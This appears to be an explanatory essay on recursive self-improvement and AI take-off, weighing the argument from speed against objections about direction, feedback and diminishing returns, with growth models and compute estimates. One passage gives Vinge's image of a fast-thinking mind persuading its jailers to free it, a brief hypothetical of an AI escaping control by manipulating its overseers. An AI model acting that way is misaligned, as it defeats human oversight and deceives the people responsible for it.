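# Recursive self-improvement and AI take-off: what tireless speed can do, and whether it needs direction

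## The argument from speed and the objection from direction

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems contribute to research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. The phrase once suggested a single program rewriting its own code, but it now has a broader meaning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on the website of the research organisation Forethought, applies it to projects where people still do almost all the work, projects where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon fade.

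A take-off is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster than before because AI is doing the research. How abrupt it would be is disputed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a take-off "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years. Steady growth would not produce either, so the growth rate itself has to rise. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2 per cent a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that one doubling every two years still needs twenty.

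AI can progress through hardware or software. Hardware progress means more or better chips, and it has to wait for factories, power supplies and money. Software progress means better algorithms and training methods on existing chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* combines the two in the formula $L = C \times A$, where $L$ is the amount of AI labour, $C$ the computing power used to run it, and $A$ the efficiency with which the software uses that power. If a new method halves the computing power that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. A software intelligence explosion would be a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, driven by better algorithms and training alone, with hardware and human staff held fixed. The formula counts workers but ignores their ability, so the paper's preferred term is "labour explosion". Besides the computing power that runs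 them, AI researchers also need research compute, which is the computing power for their experiments.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea several times. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a route. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and then one equal to the baby Newton for a little more money. They educate this last machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before,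 with giant strides in medicine every month. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machines might have a ceiling, in which case they would be fast, useful and uninspired, but he thought there was probably none.

The best-known version of the argument came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine, he wrote, is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely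 than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

Much of Good's argument follows from his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats everyone at machine design. The explosion follows less easily because it requires the steps to repeat, with each generation of machines creating more intelligent ones, as Chalmers makes explicit in *The Singularity*. Good's short passage gives no reason why each improvement should be as large as the last. It also doesn't estimate the generation time, which is the calendar time from one system to the improved successor that replaces it in research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the generation time as pivotal.

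Good's machine also has excellent judgement by definition, because deciding which problem to work on is an intellectual activity. This protects the 1965 argument from an objection that can be raised against its modern version.

### The argument from speed

The modern relative starts from a humbler machine, one no cleverer than a competent researcher. What it has is quantity. Call the amount of thinking work that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it, research effort. The argument then runs:

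1. AI systems can do research work faster than people and without rest, and their operators can run as many copies as the available computers allow.
2. Progress in a field rises with the research effort that goes into it.
3. Building better AI is research work of this kind, and a better AI system supplies more research effort than the one before.
4. So AI progress accelerates.
5. The same systems can work in other fields, so progress there accelerates too.

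Lines 1 to 3 are premises, and lines 4 and 5 are conclusions. Line 5 also depends on the unstated premise that other fields respond to extra effort much as AI research does.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, illustrates premise 1 with a human-level AI that runs at human speed. If hardware improved for ten years at the historical rate known as Moore's law, a machine of the same cost would do the same work a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, take a college course, including homework, in ten minutes, and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

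Premise 2 claims less than it may seem to. It would hold even if a thousand times the effort brought only fifty times the progress, which would still be dramatic. Thorstad's main doubt about how much progress the effort would bring is that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so the same effort yields less and less. This doubt is separate from the objection from direction, because it would stand even if every researcher always knew exactly what to try next.

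This became a practical question in 2026. Leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI systems design and build their successors, and METR, an independent evaluator, has concluded that AI's help with research probably explains most of a recent speed-up at the AI company Anthropic. Whether such a speed-up compounds or stalls determines how long companies and governments have to understand one system before the next arrives.

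### Three versions of the objection

Effort turns into progress only under conditions that speed and copying do not supply. Somebody has to pick, from an enormous number of things to try, one that is worth the effort. There has to be a standard that separates an improvement from a mere change. And the attempt has to produce an informative result. Where one of these is missing, a worker who is a thousand times faster produces a thousand times as many untested guesses, and sorting them is more work. The objector can grant that the machine never tires, that it is cheap to copy, and even that it reasons better than any person, because progress is still limited by whatever is scarcest.

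People who make this objection often reject different premises, and each version of the objection needs different evidence.

- **No target.** A target is a standard by which a result counts as an improvement. Without one, AI research may turn out endless new systems, but nothing makes the next one better, and the second half of premise 3 fails.
- **No judgement.** Research judgement is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and reading their results. A machine without it does the routine parts of research very fast. Premise 1 is then false as it stands, because what the machine does quickly is only a part of research work.
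- **No feedback.** The machine may steer perfectly well and still have to wait for experiments. Here premise 2 gives way: past some point, more thinking adds little.

Strictly speaking, direction covers only the target and the judgement. Feedback belongs in the debate too, because critics of take-off seldom distinguish the three.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that a problem-solving method makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats random chance across all possible problems. If that is right,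 a machine told to become more intelligent has nothing to aim at.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds without any pattern, whereas our world has many patterns. He illustrates this with two predictors for a coin of unknown bias. The first always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. The second follows Laplace's rule of succession: after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ of landing heads. Its estimate starts at one half, reaches about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails, and eventually approaches the true bias of any coin. However, it never detects that a sequence strictly alternates, which a person sees at once. Predictors can therefore be roughly ordered from less to more general, relative to the orderly world people live in.

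I think Yudkowsky wins this exchange, but the prize is small.

A standard can make sense in principle without providing a verifier, a procedure that checks a result against the target. Each coin flip corrects the estimate given by Laplace's rule, but a laboratory has no comparable series of outcomes for checking whether its new model is a better scientist.

The same limit applies to Yudkowsky's favourite example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and reached a level far above humans. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a machine must take as long to learn as civilisation did. But the designers had fixed the goal in advance, the rules of Go determine who has won, and simulated games are quick enough to provide abundant feedback. The program's success is therefore evidence about what speed can do when these conditions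 are already met.

Chollet's other objection concerns feedback and surroundings. He argues that the environment is the bottleneck in designing AI, and that human brains, in the words Yudkowsky quotes, "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky answers with a thought experiment. If AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, and they had computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress might be fifty times faster. If only the computers ran a thousand times faster, progress might be five times faster at most. Yudkowsky offers no data for these guesses, but they narrow the disagreement, because they imply that most of the extra thinking would be wasted and that progress would still be much faster.

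Chollet also points out that self-improving loops are common (better robots build better robots, and money makes money) and argues that they tend to produce progress that is linear or levels off. Yudkowsky objects that a nuclear chain reaction is a positive feedback loop too, so slow loops are little evidence of how fast another might run. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracies, but offers no evidence for this explanation in his reply.

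In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the no-feedback version "thinkism", the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045 and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much", because nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. That takes experiments, and a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up when the observer thinks faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but somebody has to test them against the real thing, which takes calendar time.

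Kelly expects a super AI to speed up science, and hopes the effect will be significant, but he rejects the idea that progress would be instant. His examples come from medicine, nuclear fusion and particle physics. In AI research the experiments run on computers, so researchers wait for compute rather than for cells to divide. Kelly's essay is therefore strongest against line 5, the step to other fields, and counts against line 4 only to the extent that research compute is scarce. A later restatement, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds imagination, intuition and perseverance to the list of what intelligence lacks. The first two belong to judgement. Perseverance is an odd inclusion, since a machine that never tires has more of it than any person.

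An even earlier objection appears at the end of Good's 1962 essay, in a note by one of the volume's editors. The editor suggests that even a very good artificial intelligence might fail to solve some problems for a very long time, citing psychical research, where able scientists had worked for decades without decisive progress. Today, a more likely explanation is that there was nothing to find. Either way, it is a good example of research in which more effort brings no more information.

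The version of the argument that needs no judgement has a long history within AI. Good granted in 1965 that machines were faster and more accurate and people more imaginative, but added that much of the imagination in chess reduces to routine, because ideas that take an amateur some inspiration are habit to a master. Hall, however, describes a dictum popular among AI researchers that it is a fallacy, the "bootstrap fallacy", to think a machine could improve itself without limit. The dictum was based on decades of learning programs that started well and then stalled. The programs that came closest to unlimited self-improvement were Douglas Lenat's AM, which searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which also searched for better rules of thumb to guide its search.

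One explanation Hall considers is inductive bias, the leaning towards certain kinds of answer that every learner needs. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a narrow learner gets stuck. Running it faster only gets it stuck sooner. Hall therefore distinguishes speed from the capacity to learn, arguing that chimpanzees would never build a chimp-level AI, however long they worked at it. Vernor Vinge makes a similar point by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. Hall suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially.

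Hall nevertheless rejects the dictum, citing the scientific community. Individual scientists get their biases wrong and cling to them, but a community can try many biases until one fits some part of reality, and its learning has no visible upper limit. If engineers can build a human-level machine, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but needs many AI systems at the level of research scientists, so a take-off would come more slowly than others had imagined. Hall also expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, a forecast that looks weaker now that AI systems help to write the code of their successors. The point about communities holds up better. Copying can quickly produce many AI researchers, but identical copies start with identical biases, and the community in Hall's argument succeeds because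 its members have different ones.

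## What working faster, longer and in many copies adds

Premise 1 of the argument from speed combines three advantages AI systems have over people: they can work longer hours, think faster and run in many copies. The gains differ greatly in size, and a project that benefits from one may get little from another.

### Hours and pace

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so a machine that never stops works about 4.4 times as long. This gain is certain but modest, and it comes only once, because a system that already runs day and night cannot add more hours. Estimates of AI labour sometimes count the extra hours as extra workers. The standard digital employee in *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) works a 40-hour week, so hardware that ran for all 168 hours could support four of them in shifts.

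In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris argued that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones. He concluded that a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. His arithmetic is sound, since a million weeks is about 19,200 years. Because he counts continuous thought, that would be 84,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

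The argument is weak where it moves from the speed of circuits to the speed of minds. The million-fold ratio compares components, as does the same ratio Nick Bostrom gives on the website Edge for artificial and biological neurons. How fast a mind thinks also depends on how many steps each thought takes. Today's language models think by writing text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Leading agents produced about 100 tokens a second in early 2026, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* A two-gigahertz processor goes through 20 million cycles in the hundredth of a second that each token takes, so the huge calculation behind each token uses up nearly all the circuits' speed.

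Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 estimate from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute. That is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or roughly 8 a second. On this measure an AI agent thinks about 12 times as fast as a person, so running one for a week yields 12 weeks of continuous thought, not 20,000 years. That is still 2,016 hours, about as many as a person works in a year.

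Twelve may be too high, because a model can need more tokens than a person for the same job. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. Generating those tokens one after another at 100 a second would take between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours, so the model could be anywhere from nearly four times faster than a person to nearly three times slower. These figures will change as models and chips improve. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that AI systems doing research would think 50 times as fast as people by the end of 2027, but Harris's premise is 20,000 times that.

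### From chips to copies

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each person takes decades to train. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes people as benefiting only from innovation, and AI systems as benefiting from both innovation and replication.

To turn a stock of chips into a number of workers, let $C$ be the calculations the chips can perform in a day, $f$ the calculations behind one token, and $w$ the number of tokens that match one person's working day. The number of workers is then

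$$N = \frac{C}{f \times w}$$

Epoch AI worked this out in 2025 for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) for running models, enough for about $10^{25}$ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's traffic gives about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settles on 19 trillion. The answer varies enormously with $w$, which is hard to choose.

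| What counts as one person's working day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens, from the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens, from GPT-5's usage on METR's software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The computing power of a human brain, taken as $10^{15}$ calculations a second | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combines the first two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, so even the low end would be 40 times as many. But the estimate covers only tasks that the AI can already do, and OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to put the whole workforce on research.

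Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* cites an October 2026 report which found that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. These totals cover all uses of AI worldwide. *Counting AGIs* quotes a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of perhaps 100 million human equivalents, running "soon after at 10x+ human speed".

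Forecasts of how many AI copies will run, and how fast, are easy to misread because number and speed use the same chips. A company that can generate a billion tokens a second can run ten million agents at 100 tokens a second or one million at 1,000. AI 2027 forecasts about a million copies running at 50 times human speed on 6 per cent of a leading company's computing power. That equals the thinking time of 50 million people working at human speed. This total already includes the extra speed, so multiplying it by 50 again would count the same chips twice.

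It matters whether a company spends its budget on more workers or faster ones, because ten ordinary workers and one worker ten times as fast are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet, where a person working ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Copies help when a job splits into parts that can be done at the same time. A fast mind can do those parts in turn, so it can do whatever a group of comparable total capacity can do, and it can also handle jobs in which each step depends on the last. Identical copies lack the variety that helps a human group, and they may repeat one another's projects.

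### The speed explosion

None of the figures so far include feedback. The idea that faster machines design still faster machines goes by the name "speed explosion" in Chalmers, who quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that the two years are researchers' working time. Once AI systems do the research at human speed, the first doubling still takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the next two take six months. The total is

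$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After $n$ doublings, $4(1 - 2^{-n})$ years have passed and the machines run $2^n$ times as fast. Any finite number of doublings takes less than four years, so in theory speed goes to infinity by the end of the fourth year.

Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the original concerns numbers more than speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from computing costs that halve every four years and assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, machines included. If $c$ is the size of that community and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start, and $R$ is annual spending on artificial scientists, then

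$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac, \qquad A = \frac{\ln 2}{4}$$

Spending adds scientists, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending then adds more scientists. At $R = 0.1$, a rate that would take ten years to match the human community at the starting price, $c$ becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations break down, and he instead predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over those 11 years.

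Yudkowsky's series works only if nothing outside the designers' minds takes a fixed amount of time. After the twentieth doubling, the machines run about a million times as fast as at the start, the speed Harris had in mind, and two minutes of the four years remain. The designers then have one minute to design the next generation of chips, manufacture it and move into it.

If manufacturing takes three months per generation however fast anyone thinks, the first doubling takes 27 months and the first ten take about six and a half years instead of four. Every later doubling takes a little over three months. From then on, speed grows at a steady exponential rate and never reaches infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* judges it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

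The economist Robin Hanson (1996) soon objected, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, that computer power does not equal smartness and that Yudkowsky had given too little reason to expect a doubling every two subjective years. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, conceded much of this. He wrote that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AI systems would need exactly as long for each one as people do. He still considered the scenario pessimistic because it left out gains in intelligence. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as logically independent, so either could explode without the other. He accepts that physics would keep both finite, but thinks that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits.

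### Waiting

A fixed delay limits a single project just as it limits the series. Computer engineers use a formula for this, Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction $p$ of a project consists of thinking and the thinking becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A 100-day project might consist of 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for experiments. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the 60 days to 6, so the project takes 46 days and runs about 2.2 times as fast. With unlimited thinking speed, it takes 40 days and runs 2.5 times as fast. Going from ten times human speed to Harris's million saves only six days. Even an infinitely fast mind could make the whole project ten times as fast only if thinking took up at least 90 per cent of the original time.

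The law assumes a fixed amount of waiting, which is too pessimistic for a researcher who can use extra thinking to avoid slow experiments. If more careful planning halved the 40 days of waiting, the project with tenfold thinking speed would take 26 days, a speedup of 3.8 times. Copies can't shorten an experiment, but ten copies can run ten separate projects at once, so the lab gets ten results instead of one from the same 40 days of waiting. In AI research this works only if the lab has enough compute to run the experiments side by side.

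### Speed without quality

Even a fast worker who never has to wait might lack the ability the work requires. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "weak superhumanity" for minds that merely think fast. Such minds could still be formidable. Vinge argues that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would find a way to talk them into opening the door. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than a higher clock speed. Vinge doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight, but adds that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired. Speed would then multiply whatever the rewiring had made possible.

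Bostrom makes a similar division, which also covers copies. As *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. Bostrom allows that each could eventually bring about the others, so a mind that was only fast might in time invent a better one. The argument from speed depends on this possibility. But as Vinge's example of the dog illustrates, a mind can think its way to an improvement only if it could reach the necessary ideas given enough time.

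The standard economic model of research adds up all research labour in a single unit, which implies that some number of ordinary researchers always equals one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and for the same reason doubts that enough copies of a weaker AI can replace a stronger one.

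Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. More efficient software supplies more AI labour for the first group but does nothing for the second. The tasks complement one another, so the human ones become the bottleneck. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by at most

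$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When $\sigma$ is zero, this is Amdahl's limit again, with human-only tasks in place of waiting. At Tadepalli's working value of 0.61 the ceiling is higher: about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine tenths. Sheer numbers can therefore accomplish a great deal, but only once the AI is good enough to do most kinds of work that research involves.

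The comparison with students holds better for some problems than for others. If each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Many mediocre workers can then replace an expert, provided that somebody can recognise the right answer among a thousand candidates. But extra attempts don't help if each one has no chance of succeeding. Identical copies also do worse than this calculation predicts, because they tend to fail in the same ways and so their attempts are not independent.

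Defenders of the argument from speed can fairly reply that current AI models can partly make up for lower ability by thinking for longer. The same model often gives a better answer when it writes more tokens first, because it can try several approaches, check its steps and abandon the approaches that fail. Developers can therefore choose, to some extent, between training a better model and letting a weaker one think for longer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* uses this trade-off. Extra thinking is also getting cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a budget that paid for one attempt at that level would pay for about 13 a year later.

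That measurement tracks the price of reaching a fixed standard, so it does not show how far thinking for longer can raise the standard. It also combines the effect of better models with that of cheaper computing. Benchmark problems come with a way of marking the answers, which is what makes repeated attempts useful. Results are weaker on more ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI had noted in 2025 that people could do many tasks that AI systems could not do with any amount of computing power.

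Longer thinking also uses the same supply of tokens as running agents faster or running more copies. On a fixed set of chips, a company that lets each agent use ten times as many tokens per problem solves a tenth as many problems. At 100 tokens a second, each answer also takes ten times as long unless the agent can explore several lines of thought at once.

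## When the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

However a company divides its chips between faster agents, more copies and longer thinking, it is using them to increase research effort. Premise 2 of the argument from speed is that this effort brings progress, and premise 3 is that progress in AI brings more effort. Together they form a feedback loop, but the loop can fade if every improvement is harder to find than the last. The extra researchers that one improvement makes possible may then be too few to find the next one in the same time. Economists have a standard equation for how research effort and rising difficulty together affect the rate of progress, and most recent models of a software intelligence explosion start from it.

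### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. It accounts for a puzzle about the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially and economic growth stayed roughly constant. In Jones's model,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of the technology. In models of AI research it is usually the efficiency of the software.
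- $dA/dt$ is the amount by which $A$ rises per unit of time.
- $L$ is the amount of research labour at work.
- $\delta$ is the productivity of that labour, meaning how much progress it makes for a given $L$ and $A$.
- $\lambda$ is the duplication penalty. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.8 they make it only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them repeat or obstruct one another's work.
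- $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, a fixed staff improves the technology by the same percentage every year. Above 0, the percentage shrinks as the technology advances.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. With a fixed staff and $\beta$ at 0.5, the percentage growth rate halves each time the technology becomes four times as good.

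A field can therefore keep up a steady growth rate only by adding researchers. If research labour grows at a rate $n$ and the technology at a rate $g$, the top of the fraction grows at $\lambda n$ and the bottom at $\beta g$. For steady growth these must be equal, so $g/n = \lambda/\beta$. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A field whose efficiency doubled every eight months while its research effort doubled every twelve would have returns of 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for an explosion as a comparison between the past growth of algorithm quality and that of research inputs.

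### Closing the loop

Jones had human researchers in mind. Once AI systems do all the research, $L$ is $C \times A$, computing power times software efficiency. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and a growth rate of $\delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$. In a software intelligence explosion the chips are fixed, so $C$ stays constant and everything depends on the exponent $\lambda - \beta$. Better software raises the growth rate through $\lambda$, because it lets the same chips run more researchers, and lowers it through $\beta$, because it uses up the easier ideas. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every improvement makes the next percentage gain come sooner. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If $\beta$ is larger, the loop fades.

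The literature uses the letter $r$ for two different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$. Elsewhere it is usually the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Both equal 1 when $\lambda = \beta$ and exceed 1 when $\lambda > \beta$, so either one shows which loops accelerate, but their values can differ. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6.

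These two values make a useful example. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23, so each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the whole infinite series adds up to

$$\frac{12}{1-2^{-0.3}} \approx 64 \text{ months}$$

With the values swapped, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and the series has no limit.

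| Improvement in the software | $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda = \beta$ | $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (1 doubling) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 3.4 years | 5 years | 7.9 years |
| 1,024 times (10 doublings) | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| about a million times (20 doublings) | 5.2 years | 20 years | 273 years |

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare the growth of the AI workforce with the rising difficulty of research by counting papers. In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six, four researchers need four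 and a half months for the eighteen, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and all the doublings together take eight months. The workforce doubles each time, so the loop accelerates if the number of papers per doubling grows by a factor of less than two.

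### How fast, and for how long

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ determines whether the loop accelerates, and the difference $\lambda-\beta$ determines how sharply. Halving both values in the example, to 0.4 and 0.25, leaves the ratio, which measures the returns to research effort, at 1.6. But each doubling then takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and the limit moves from 64 months to about 121. A forecast that reports only the returns to research effort therefore omits information needed to judge speed.

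Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an example that uses historical estimates for three subfields of AI. The estimates average 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. AI systems then make as much progress in about five weeks as they would have made in a year at the original pace.

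A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is odd, though. Most models cap it at 1, because a higher value means that researchers each get more done as their number grows. If $\lambda$ were 1 and the returns stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months. Chan and colleagues themselves raise a larger worry, which is that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year. With a constant $\lambda$, unlimited labour brings unlimited progress instantly, which can't be right when some problems have to be solved in sequence.

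A fading loop can also be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation has cut the doubling time of AI software to one month. With returns of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They very roughly estimate that the most capable AI systems were already improving at a similar rate in 2025, including gains from growing hardware. With returns of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so software improves 32-fold in about two and a half months, compared with only fourfold over the same period with returns of 0.7.

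Exactly exponential growth looks like a coincidence in these models, because it requires $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to be equal. Eth and Davidson point out that people's reactions to AI progress could still produce it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and dropped them when infections fell, which held the virus's reproduction number near 1 for long periods. Similarly, people alarmed by accelerating AI might slow it down, then grow impatient and let it speed up again.

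Returns above 1 cannot last forever either, because there is a best possible program for any set of chips. How much room remains is hard to estimate. Eth and Davidson start from the common estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, or about $10^{24}$ over the 30 years or so it takes to become a productive adult. The largest training runs in early 2025 used close to $10^{26}$, so there was room for a hundredfold gain just to match the efficiency of human learning, and they expect the gap to be wider by the time AI research is fully automated. A hundredfold gain is less than seven doublings. If the loop in the first column of the table had no more room than that, it would end up about four times as fast as it began. A take-off that goes much further would require software far more efficient than the human brain, or returns well above 1.6.

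### Growth without an asymptote

In the first column of the table, software becomes infinitely efficient after 64 months. Hardly anyone working on these models expects this to happen. The result comes from assuming that the growth of $A$ depends on a fixed power of $A$ and that improvements feed back instantly. Ord's paper relaxes both assumptions.

The evidence for the fixed power is indirect. Eth and Davidson cite experience curves, the finding that the cost of many products falls by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held for decades in transistors and solar panels, but it mostly concerns practice in manufacturing. They also concede that a mistake about the form of the equation could overturn their analysis.

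Ord replaces the power with an arbitrary function, $dA/dt = f(A)$. The time that $A$ takes to reach infinity is then

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

and there is a vertical asymptote only if this integral is finite. For $f(A) = A^2$ it equals $1/A_0$, so growth reaches infinity on a definite date. For $f(A) = A \log A$ the integral is infinite. Growth is still faster than any exponential, because the number of digits in $A$ doubles at regular intervals (10, then 100, then 10,000, then 100 million), but $A$ is finite at every date. Such growth could occur if better software allowed more researchers and each one learned a little from all the others. Ord admits that the case is narrow, since any duplication or depletion of ideas would spoil it.

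Generation time greatly widens the range of cases in which growth accelerates without reaching infinity. A new AI system contributes nothing to research until somebody has designed, trained and deployed it, so $A$ rises in steps. If $A$ starts at 2 and each step adds $A^2$, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. With three-month steps, software improves more than a millionfold in a year, but it never reaches infinity because only finitely many steps fit into any finite period. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity in six weeks.

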